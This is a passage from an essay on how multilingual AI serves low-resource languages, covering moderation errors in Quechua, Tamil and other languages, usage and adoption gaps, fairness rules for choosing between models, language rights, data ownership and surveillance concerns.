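Other companies use multilingual models in similar ways. Google's Perspective API scores comments for toxicity in 18 languages, and the dating app Bumble looks for abusive messages in at least 15, according to *Lost in Translation*, a report from the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023). Nicholas and Bhatia warn that such models carry English associations into other languages. For example, a model may link "dove" with peace in every language, although the Basque word for dove, "uso", can be an insult.

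### Harmful posts left up, harmless posts removed

CDT then spent 18 months on field studies of Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the four cases. The researchers interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. The group sizes below are calculated from the published percentages.

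| Language | Respondents | Had a post removed or restricted | Worried about hate speech in their region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58% | 82% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41% | 77% |
| Swahili | 143 | 22% | 76% |

One user experienced both kinds of error in the same dispute. They repeatedly reported a post that harassed them, but the platform left it up. When they posted screenshots of the abuse, the platform removed them.

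Former Quechua moderators said harmful posts survived because the company had translated its rules from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some Quechua insults had no Spanish equivalent, so the moderators had no rule to apply. Some users exploited the weak enforcement by posting in Quechua what they expected the platform to remove in Spanish. Tamil-speaking users said platforms ignored caste-based abuse because the American rules did not cover attacks based on caste.

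Wrongful removals are harder to confirm, because the survey relies on users' memories and some of their posts probably did break the rules. Swahili speakers reported the fewest removals and named breaking the rules as a main reason for them. About two thirds of the Tamil respondents whose posts had been removed or restricted thought the platforms wanted to silence them. Maghrebi Arabic speakers often connected removals with posts about the war in Gaza. Elswah and colleagues did not draw a random sample of users or check the posts against the rules, so the percentages show that the complaint is common but do not measure how often moderation goes wrong.

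The gravest case concerns a harassment campaign against Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian professor, which led to legal action against Meta. The AI Incident Database article on the legal action says the case shows a lack of human moderators in some Ethiopian languages, and that Meta relies on multilingual AI for moderation. XLM-R's pretraining data included Amharic and a little Oromo but no Tigrinya, so weak detection is plausible. However, the article gives no evidence of how any classifier handled the posts, and a shortage of moderators could have produced the same result even with good software.

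### How much a model explains

The clearest link between these errors and language technology is in Quechua. A representative of one social media company told Elswah and colleagues that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. This surprised the Quechua linguists and engineers they interviewed, who thought the technology was not ready. Moderators in the Tamil study reviewed posts that software had translated into English, without being told the original language.

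Translating first can be a reasonable choice. In Ebing and Glavaš's tests on Indigenous languages of the Americas, it gave better entailment results than zero-shot transfer. But translation can lose the word that makes a post abusive. Aliya Bhatia of CDT told Fortune (2025) that models make up translations for unfamiliar words. A moderator who sees only the translation cannot notice the mistake.

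The way people write online makes the task harder still. North Africans often write Arabic in Latin letters, young Kenyans use Sheng, a fast-changing variety of Swahili, and Tamil speakers mix in English and use Latin letters. Training text in these languages seldom looks like that. Much of the Tamil text, for example, comes from government documents and classical literature. Users also disguise words, for example by putting spaces between Tamil characters, which would defeat many classifiers in any language.

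Much of the trouble comes from how companies run human moderation, not from models. Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, or one every 29 to 41 seconds in an eight-hour shift. Tunisians reviewed posts from the Gulf in a dialect they knew less well, and Kenyans handled most of the Tanzanian posts. Company policy also varies by country. TikTok allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed the same content from Tanzania. A Tanzanian whose video disappeared might blame bad software even though the moderator had followed the rule exactly.

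The survey results do not follow pretraining coverage either. XLM-R's training text included Tamil but no Quechua, yet Tamil speakers reported the most removals. Poor model performance could still be a cause, since a system that cannot interpret Quechua might remove very little of it, and platforms do not all use XLM-R. The number of removals is therefore not a measure of model quality.

In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages, and found systemic obstacles beyond the shortage of data. Elswah and colleagues describe one such obstacle, which is that few companies seem to use the datasets and lists of slurs that local researchers have collected. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Meta, still called detecting toxic text across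 languages a significant challenge because so many languages lack training data.

### What companies do not publish

An audit could settle much of this. Auditors would draw random posts in each language, have native speakers judge them against the platform's rules, and compute two rates:

miss rate = harmful posts left up / all harmful posts

false removal rate = harmless posts removed / all harmless posts

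Judging a moderation classifier requires both the share of abuse it misses and the share of harmless posts it removes, because a company can reduce either error by increasing the other. Lowering the score at which the classifier removes a post catches more abuse but also removes more harmless posts. A weaker classifier removes more harmless posts for the same amount of abuse caught, so speakers of the same language can reasonably complain about both errors.

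Small differences in the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged matter a great deal, because harmless posts far outnumber hateful ones, just as Persian web pages outnumber Gilaki ones. Suppose people write a million posts, 1% of them hateful, and the software catches 80% of the hateful ones, or 8,000. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless posts, it removes 990 of them, and 11% of all removals are mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1%, it removes 9,900, and 55% of all removals are mistakes.

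Meta's public accounts of XLM-R and its proactive rate do not give either rate for any language. Elswah and colleagues found that companies also keep their contracts with moderation firms secret, and that moderators work from detailed rules that users cannot read. They could not find out who reviewed Quechua posts at one major company before it hired Indigenous-language moderators a few years ago. They ask platforms to tell users whether a person or a program made each decision, and whether the program had any training in the language of the post. Nicholas and Bhatia had already asked companies in 2023 to say which languages they use these models in.

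### Captions, translation and chatbots

Sometimes the problem is that no tool exists. One Tamil speaker asked an American captioning service to improve its Tamil and learned that this was not a priority. A Quechua musician could not get captions for music videos made partly to share the language. In both cases the link to missing technology is direct, but two interviews cannot show how common these experiences are.

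Nicholas and Bhatia write that people who speak languages other than English may have more difficulty getting critical information, public services and even asylum, and cite a 2019 news investigation into immigration officials' use of Google Translate to vet refugees. They advise governments never to let large language models decide such cases without human oversight. A mistranslated asylum claim can do far more harm than a mistranslated online post, and the applicant may have no way of knowing about the error.

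Records of chatbot use also show people switching languages. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The share of users who mainly wrote in English was generally smaller than the share of the population that knows English in Europe and the Americas, but larger in Asia and Africa. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

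They also compared how much people used each language with the average score of 15 language models on a test of knowledge and reasoning in that language. People used languages that scored below about 65 less than a hundredth as often as English, even when those languages had as many speakers as Arabic. Above 65, use rose with the score. The African languages on the test averaged 41.3, the Asian and Oceanian ones 58.1, and those of Europe and the Americas 64.6.

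Poor performance would explain this pattern, but so would differences in who used chatbots in 2024. Early users in Nairobi or Lagos were probably better educated than their neighbours and more at ease in English. Schoolwork was the main use for most users in two thirds of the countries, and many African schools teach in English. The sample also leaves out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so it could understate the harm by missing people who tried Hausa, got nonsense and gave up.

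Models have improved greatly since then, so the 2024 pattern may no longer hold. Outsiders cannot check that pattern against the original conversations, because Daepp and Slaughter deleted them after classification to protect users' privacy.

### Whether language holds back adoption

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in each country who use AI. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, used these estimates for 147 countries to test whether language matters once income and infrastructure are taken into account. In 2025 the share averaged 9.9% in countries whose main language is low-resource and 21.3% elsewhere. Most of the former are poor, so the comparison had to allow for that:

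1. They classified each country by its dominant language, using the amount of text in FineWeb2 to judge how well resourced the language was.
2. They estimated e, the probability that a country with a given income, electricity supply, internet access and age structure would be a low-resource-language country.
3. They weighted the other countries so that those most like the low-resource group counted most. The usual weight is e / (1 − e), which gives a country with e = 0.8 a weight of 4 and one with e = 0.1 a weight of 0.11.
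4. They fitted a regression to the weighted data and compared the two groups.

They repeated the estimate with three other methods.

| Method | Gap in share of AI users (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted regression (main result) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting only | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting plus a separate model of AI use | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |

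All four methods find a gap of about two points, though two of the intervals just include zero. Misra and colleagues describe the gap as roughly 20%, which is 2.1 points divided by the low-resource group's 10.0%. Relative to the 12.1% they estimate these countries would otherwise reach, the shortfall is 17%. The 2.1-point gap is less than a fifth of the raw difference of 11.4 points. The rest is associated with income, electricity, internet access and age.

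The comparison also rests on fewer countries than it seems to. Heavy weights on a few countries reduce the information in a sample, and a standard formula gives its effective size:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The figure for the comparison group is 21.1, so in effect about 21 countries are used to estimate what the low-resource group would look like with a better-served language.

Assigning one language to each country is crude. Nigeria, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource because of English, Spanish and French, although many of their people mainly speak other languages. Indonesia counts as low-resource, but the same paper classes Indonesian as a mid-resource language. Counting countries like Nigeria as high-resource would tend to hide part of a real language effect. Other classification rules gave similar or larger gaps.

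Missing controls could bias the result the other way. The regression omits schooling and literacy, and countries with less of either may use less AI in any language. The measure of AI use is also uncertain. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* explains that it comes from the company's own usage data, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and its internet access. If those adjustments are poor where few people own a computer, the error would mostly affect the low-resource group.

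Misra and colleagues found no sign that the language gap changed between 2024 and 2025. More recent figures compare the richer Global North with the poorer Global South, which differs from the language divide because the South includes speakers of Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news outlet, AI use in the first quarter of 2026 was 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. A Chinese news report on Microsoft's data, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives 28.8% and 16.2% for the second quarter. The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but the North's rate stayed at about 1.8 times the South's.

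Changes in use within one country are more informative, because its wealth and schooling barely change from one quarter to the next. Microsoft links rising use in Japan to models that have become better at Japanese. Use there rose from 22.5% to 24.7% in the second quarter, the largest proportional increase of any country. But Japan is rich and Japanese has plenty of text, so this is weak evidence about Amharic or Hausa. Daepp and Slaughter suggest treating the release of each improved model as a natural experiment. If a new model is much better at Hausa but no better at French, and use jumps in northern Nigeria but not in neighbouring French-speaking cities, the difference would be hard to explain by income or internet access.

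## Fairness arguments for closing the gap, and objections

Test scores and usage figures can show that a product works worse in Oromo than in English, but arguing that this is unfair, or that someone has a duty to fix it, also requires a moral premise. People who make these arguments start from different premises, which can lead them to choose different models.

Suppose a company needs one model for English, Amharic and Oromo. On some task, model A scores 90, 85 and 40 in these languages, and model B scores 75, 72 and 60. The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. Neither model is better in every language, so the company needs a rule for choosing.

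| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average over languages | 71.7 | 69.0 | A |
| Highest minimum | 40 | 60 | B |
| Smallest gap between best and worst | 50 | 15 | B |
| Highest average over users, global product (100 million English, 10 million Amharic, 1 million Oromo) | 89.1 | 74.6 | A |
| Highest average over users, Ethiopian clinic service (5% English, 35% Amharic, 60% Oromo) | 58.3 | 65.0 | B |
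| Most languages scoring at least 55 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Most languages scoring at least 80 | 2 | 0 | A |

Weighting scores by number of speakers can favour either model. Model A leads Model B by 15 points in English and 13 in Amharic but trails by 20 in Oromo, so B has the higher average only if Oromo speakers make up more than about 40% of users. For the global product, B would never score higher on Blasi and colleagues' measure, however it balances languages against speakers, because Oromo, the smallest of the three languages, cannot get more than a third of the weight.

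A company that can afford to run both models should use A for English and Amharic and B for Oromo. The conflict arises when it can run only one, and companies use multilingual encoders in large part because a single model is convenient.

### Equal service for users of one product

The most familiar complaint is that the same product works worse for some people than for others. In *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way*, Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2024) call for models that perform evenly across groups. Their example is Maya, a fictional Canadian school administrator whose new teaching tool works well for pupils who write in English but misunderstands those who write in the local French dialect.

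The argument assumes that whoever offers a product to everyone owes each user the same quality, whatever their language. It also needs evidence that the model causes the gap. Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity*, define language modelling bias as "uneven per-language performance under similar test conditions". Similar conditions are hard to achieve. For example, the program that scored the French mathematics test misread correct answers.

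Rust and Søgaard (2023), in *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, state the ideal formally. A model M is linguistically fair if

loss(M, language i) = loss(M, language j) for every pair of languages

where the loss is a measure of error. They point out that a model giving random answers meets this condition trivially. On a three-way test it would score about 33 in English, Amharic and Oromo, a perfectly equal result that helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

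Defenders of equal service can answer this objection by using equality to limit which models are acceptable. A developer could pick the model with the highest average among those whose gap stays below, say, 20 points, which would select model B. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) accept equal accuracy as a long-term goal but warn that insisting on it now could mean choosing a worse model overall, since languages start with very different amounts of data.

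Levelling down is also avoidable in principle. Rust and Søgaard note that an encoder that gave a sentence and its translation identical vectors would do equally well in both languages. Real encoders are far from this, especially for languages with little text.

### Priority to the worst-off language

Choudhury and Deshpande prefer a rule based on the work of John Rawls, the American philosopher who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. Applied to models, the rule is to choose the one whose lowest score is highest:

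best model = the M that maximises min over j of score(M, language j)

If two models tie on the lowest score, the developer compares their second-lowest scores, and so on. The rule selects B.

Choudhury and Deshpande show that several conditions that look modest on their own together require choosing the model with the highest minimum score across languages. A model that is at least as good in every language is better. If two models differ in only two languages, the one with the smaller gap is better, provided it raises the lower score as well as reducing the higher one. Reordering the languages, or putting every score through the same increasing function, should not change the choice. The result also depends on a technical assumption about the range of available models.

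The condition about scale is the most open to question. Averages violate it, because model A has the higher ordinary average but B has the higher geometric mean (68.7 against 67.4), which averages the logarithms of the scores. The minimum satisfies it, because rescaling never changes which model has the higher minimum. But a developer who thinks ten more correct answers are worth the same whatever the starting score has good reason to use the ordinary scale, and can reject both the condition and the conclusion that depends on it.

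Choudhury and Deshpande also give a reason to choose B that does not depend on caring most about the worst-off. A developer often does not know who will use a model. In the worst case, all the users speak the language it handles worst, so A scores 40 and B scores 60. A developer who wants the best average but expects the least favourable mix of users will choose B too.

They applied the rule to the scores Hu and colleagues published for XTREME. On three tasks, this led them to choose MMTE, an encoder taken from a translation model, over XLM-R, which had the higher average score.

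| Task | XLM-R average | XLM-R lowest | MMTE average | MMTE lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| Question answering (TyDiQA) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
| Named entity recognition | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

The case for MMTE is strong on tagging, where its average is 0.3 points lower but its score in the worst language is 27.2 points higher. It is weak on recognizing names, where following the rule lowers the average by 7.1 points and raises the lowest score only from 1.3 to 3.9. Speakers wouldn't notice the improvement, because both scores are too low to be useful. A faulty test can also produce the lowest score, so Choudhury and Deshpande advise developers to examine unusually low scores before applying any rule, and to leave a language out if its test set is unreliable.

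The languages that models serve worst are not always spoken by the most disadvantaged people. Hu and colleagues singled out Chinese and Japanese as weak languages for XLM-R, so the tagging score of 15.9 may well belong to Japanese, whose speakers are hardly disadvantaged. Rawls was writing about fairness to people, not languages. Choudhury and Deshpande treat each language as having its own claim to fair treatment because benchmarks do not measure what users gain. They concede that a predictive keyboard might help some speakers more than any entailment system.

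### Benefit to the most speakers

Someone who counts people instead of languages will ask which work would help the most people. This reasoning assumes that everyone's benefit counts equally and that a larger total benefit is better. To apply it, we need to estimate how many people would use the improved model, how much each would gain and how much the work would cost. Test scores are a poor substitute for the gain to each user.

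This principle does not automatically favour English. Chittagonian has about 13 million speakers and one model on Hugging Face, so useful software for it would probably do more good than another English model. The principle also allows for diminishing returns. If going from 40 to 60 turns a useless tool into a usable one, while going from 75 to 90 only saves some corrections, B could bring more total benefit than A even if Oromo speakers are a minority. But if small languages cost as much to support as large ones, they will always come last, and their speakers may reasonably object to that.

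Some people defend unequal results with what Choudhury and Deshpande call the desert principle. Under this principle, a gap is acceptable if it reflects how much work people have put into a language's resources, but not if it comes from luck, such as a grammar unlike that of English. Effort and luck are hard to separate, though. Blasi and colleagues found that research on a language increases with the wealth of the countries where people speak it, which means much of the effort depends on where its speakers happen to live.

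Under a weaker principle, any gap is acceptable as long as every language gains. If the existing software scored 70 in English, 65 in Amharic and 50 in Oromo, B would pass this test but A would not. Wu and Dredze's results show that mBERT also failed it, because it did worse than older systems in the languages with the smallest Wikipedias.

### Language rights

The arguments so far compare outcomes, but others must respect a right even if ignoring it would produce a better average outcome. The main text on language rights is the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Under Article 13, Indigenous peoples have the right to revitalise, use and develop their languages and pass them on to future generations. It also requires states to ensure that Indigenous peoples can understand and be understood in political, legal and administrative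 proceedings, with interpreters if necessary.

The Declaration does not mention language technology. Article 13 supports a duty to build it only if one also accepts that people cannot fully use a language today when their phones, schools and public offices do not work in it. Occhini and colleagues make this connection and cite a UNESCO estimate that 40% of the world's people cannot get an education in a language they speak or understand. They add that the states with the most technical capacity are often among the least likely to honour such commitments. Australia and the United States, for example, have thriving AI research but few models for their Indigenous languages.

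This has limits as a legal argument. The Declaration is a General Assembly resolution, which is not binding in the way a treaty is. It is addressed mainly to states, but companies build most of the models. It also protects only Indigenous peoples. *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (Bird, 2020) gives their number as 370 million, which is at most a sixth of the 2.3 billion people who speak languages in Joshi and colleagues' three lowest classes. Most speakers of Hausa or Bhojpuri would have to base their claim on something else.

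The requirement about legal and administrative proceedings is the most concrete part because it sets a minimum standard. A court that relies on poor machine translation does not meet that standard, even if the software raises the average. In the invented example, this kind of right works like the thresholds in the table. If people need a score of 55 to be understood, B satisfies everyone's right and A does not, but if they need 80, B satisfies no one's.

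### Epistemic injustice

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term epistemic injustice for wrongs done to people as knowers. She distinguished two kinds. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of their experience, or explain it to others, because the shared concepts were formed without them.

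Khanna and Li build on an argument by Paula Helm and others that multilingual software does the second kind of wrong because it represents the languages of dominant groups precisely but poorly represents concepts that matter to other communities. Swahili, for example, has separate words for rice in the field ("mpunga"), uncooked rice ("mchele") and cooked rice ("wali"). A multilingual dictionary organised around English concepts would link all three to "rice", and a translator that goes through English may then use the word for uncooked rice when cooked rice is meant.

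Khanna and Li extend the argument to testimonial injustice, which they think occurs when a system mistranslates contributions in less powerful languages or ranks them lower. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025), a study of Bengali, similarly reports that mBERT systematically dismisses, conflates or distorts dialects and styles. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) adds access injustice, in which speakers of under-represented languages receive different information from a chatbot because its developers gave their language low priority.

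Calling a model's errors testimonial injustice is the weakest step in the argument. Testimonial injustice, in Fricker's account, involves a prejudiced listener, but a model that misreads a Bengali dialect because its training data included little of it has no attitude to the speaker. Hermeneutical injustice fits better because it does not require prejudice. However, applying it requires evidence that errors fall mostly on culturally specific concepts, which ordinary benchmarks rarely provide. XNLI, SIB-200 and Belebele all consist of translated texts, so they mostly test concepts that an English writer had already put into words.

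The company therefore cannot use this argument to choose between A and B, and a model could close the gap in test scores without removing the injustice. Bella and colleagues trace language modelling bias partly to research methods that disregard what communities need. They propose building dictionaries with speakers as equal partners, which is slower than adding another hundred languages to a pretraining corpus.

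### A shared language might serve people better

Many speakers of low-resource languages also speak a language that models handle well. If a Quechua speaker can use a chatbot in Spanish, building one in Quechua adds less benefit than the number of unserved languages suggests, and governments might do more good by spending the money on teaching.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs made the case for a common language in *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011). He argues that people in different countries can work out what they owe one another only if they can talk to one another, so he welcomes the spread of English and wants ordinary people, not only elites, to learn it well. He also thinks that native English speakers benefit unfairly from other people's efforts to learn the language and should help pay for them, and that communities may protect their own language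 in the schools and public life of their territory. His argument, which is about people rather than software, supports a common language alongside local ones.

Steven Bird, a linguist and computer scientist who works with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, makes a related argument about language technology. He thinks speech recognition and machine translation should serve contact languages, such as regional varieties of English, which speakers of oral languages usually use with outsiders. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, points out that at least half of the world's people speak more than one language and use them for different purposes. Bird (2024), in *Must NLP be Extractive?*, counts about 500 languages with an institutional role and some 6,500 that are mainly oral.

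He gives the example of a tsunami warning. Software translates the warning from one standard language into another, local people who know the standard language pass it on in the contact language, and others explain it in the local languages. When people report an emergency, they often use the contact language too, and the software fails because it does not support their variety. Good support for Aboriginal English might therefore help more in a crisis than weak support for dozens of Aboriginal languages.

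This objection is strongest for small oral languages and much weaker for large ones. Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba have newspapers, schoolbooks and millions of readers, and Hausa is also a contact language across much of West Africa. Bird quotes a colleague who finds it ridiculous to use "low-resource" for both Tamil, with 75 million mostly literate speakers, and Cree, with 75,000 speakers and few written texts. If Bird's argument is right, most languages do not need translation software, but those languages probably account for a much smaller share of speakers.

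Where a shared language exists, the people who don't speak it are often older, poorer or less schooled, and so may most need help with a form or a medical leaflet. Whether the shared language is an adequate substitute depends on how well people manage in it, which researchers could test by giving the same speakers similar tasks in that language and their own.

### Small gains at high cost

Work on small languages costs more per speaker. In Joshi and colleagues' classification, class 1 languages average about 4.5 million speakers and class 0 languages about 460,000. If a good dataset cost a hypothetical $500,000, that would be 11 cents per speaker in the average class 1 language and $1.10 in the average class 0 language. For Kunwinjku, an Australian language with about 2,000 speakers, it would be $250. The resulting model would probably also be worse, since it would have less text to learn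 from.

Occhini and colleagues reply that English has become "overresourced", with so many capable systems that another adds little, whereas the same effort in an unserved language would create abilities that do not exist yet. This argument is persuasive for a language with millions of speakers, but it does not show that the same effort would produce a usable tool for a language with 2,000. English models also earn the revenue that pays for much of the work on other languages.

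The order in which languages get translation tools does not always reflect cost or demand, though. Occhini and colleagues note that Microsoft's translator added Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*, in May 2013, when Somali, Cantonese and Igbo had no machine translation.

Supporting another language does not always make a model worse in the others. When Yu and colleagues added 30 African languages to the text used to adapt an open model, scores in the original 20 did not change. This weakens the objection that each added language costs too much, but does not remove it, because each one still needs its own budget for labelled data and native-speaker checks.

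Someone who argues from rights can also reject the comparison, since courts do not refuse an interpreter just because a defendant's language is rare. But that argument supports only what the right requires, such as understanding a trial, and would not justify a chatbot for every language at any price.

### Taking data, and communities that want something else

Bird also objects to how researchers build models for small languages. Bird describes a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings and translations of a language but had no use for the linguist's dictionary or transcriptions, or for the speakers. The scientist wanted to show that software could work from raw audio alone. Bird thinks this treats people's knowledge as raw material, bypasses those with authority over it and gives them nothing they asked for.

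He bases the objection on the same Declaration that supports the argument for language rights. Article 3 gives Indigenous peoples the right to self-determination, so the speakers of a language decide whether and how to develop it, and they may choose to let it go. At a UNESCO conference on language technology in 2019, Lorna Williams of the Lil'wat First Nation in Canada described the task as working out how to maintain Indigenous languages "from our ways, from our perspective, from our point of view".

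In *Multiword Expressions and the Low-Resource Scenario*, Bird (2022) reports that his early attempts to collect data in an Aboriginal community failed, and that speech recognition, parsing and translation had no obvious role there. Guided by elders, he moved to work that interested local people. In one project, he led eight people, one at a time, round the same 18 places in a settlement of about 50 inhabitants and recorded them explaining each place to him in Kunwinjku. This produced 101 minutes of speech that newcomers can play back at each place, but that makes little sense anywhere else. Many participants were glad they did not have to write, because a new standard spelling had made people afraid of making mistakes.

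In a talk, Bird (2024) set out four options for a small language: document it, develop the full range of technologies for it, leave its speakers to use the contact language, or, as he prefers, work together on tools that help locals and newcomers understand each other.

Defenders of wider coverage can accept much of this but dispute how widely it applies. Evidence from a language with 2,000 speakers is a weak guide to what tens of millions of Yoruba speakers want. Researchers can also build datasets without taking them from a community. Native speakers annotated the news text in MasakhaNER 2.0, and contributors to a dataset can give consent, receive fair pay and keep control of the result.

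Self-determination also does not settle who speaks for a community. Elders may not want recordings to leave the land, while younger members in a distant city may want a keyboard and a translator. The Declaration assigns the right to peoples but does not say how they should settle internal disagreements.

### Better coverage also helps surveillance

Software that finds names and topics in a language works as well for the police as for a newspaper. A government with too few people to read every message in a minority language can search them all once a model handles that language. Transliteration made mBERT much better at finding Uyghur names, and Chinese authorities have monitored Uyghurs' phones on a large scale. Military and intelligence agencies have also paid for research on low-resource languages. DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the LORELEI programme to find methods that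 would work for languages of any type. The programme's stated purpose was to help in emergencies such as disasters, but analysts could use the same methods to monitor people.

Poor coverage gives speakers some protection from surveillance, but it also protects people who post abuse in Quechua that moderators would remove in Spanish. A state with money and a strong motive can also hire speakers or train its own model, so withholding a public model may hurt ordinary users more than it hurts the police.

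That reply is weaker for states that would not have invested themselves, since a free model makes reading everything cheaper. The risk also differs by task. The police would gain almost nothing from a spelling checker but a great deal from speech recognition that runs on intercepted calls. Speakers from a persecuted minority could reasonably want the spelling checker without the speech recognition, which is another reason to ask them first.

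### How funders choose languages, and who owns the data

Funders now mostly argue for closing the gap by pointing to what people could do with the technology. In the joint commitment *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the Gates Foundation and about 60 partners aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The partners include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, UNICEF, the World Bank and several African research groups. They argue that farmers, students and health workers miss useful information because the tools that provide it do not work in their languages.

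The partners name no languages and give no rule for choosing them. A target measured in people favours languages with many speakers. Joshi and colleagues' four lowest classes also happen to total 3.4 billion speakers. If these are roughly the people the partners mean, developers could reach 2.4 billion of them through 269 languages but would need another 2,191 languages to reach the rest.

The target also depends on what counts as being able to use a tool. The Gates Foundation and its partners say that AI must work well enough for speakers to do what matters to them, and they promise benchmarks, but they do not say what score would be enough. They also say that the goal can be reached without a technological breakthrough. That is plausible for Hausa or Swahili, given how much the best models have improved, but less so for languages such as Oro, in which the tested models did much worse than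 in English.

LINGUA Africa, a funding programme, selects projects rather than languages. Whitehead (2026), in *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*, reports that the projects cover languages, dialects and sign languages with more than 500 million speakers, for uses in health, farming and justice. The average is up to about ten million speakers each, so this programme also reaches mainly large languages, and only a few of Africa's more than 2,000. Tying each project to a use partly answers the worry that test scores are weak evidence of what people gain. The programme also includes sign language users, whom text-based surveys overlook.

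Governments could instead use the EQUATE index, which Occhini and colleagues suggest for allocating money in countries such as India, which has about 456 languages. Because the index measures readiness, money would go where success is most likely, which is nearly the opposite of giving priority to the worst-off.

Whichever languages funders choose, someone has to control the data. Copyright protects particular texts and recordings but not a language itself, so a speaker can license a recording, but the community that shares the language usually has no legal say. The Gates Foundation and its partners want non-proprietary data to be open to every builder. They also want consent, local ownership and data sovereignty (a community's control over how others use data about it).

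The aim of reaching the most speakers quickly can conflict with self-determination. An open licence helps with the first, since a small developer in Lagos can use the data without asking anyone. But it also lets any company train on a recording, and removing the recording later does not remove what a model has learnt from it. Self-determination favours community control. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shares its recordings and tools under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit from them. Bird kept the Kunwinjku tours private, for use only in the community where he recorded them.
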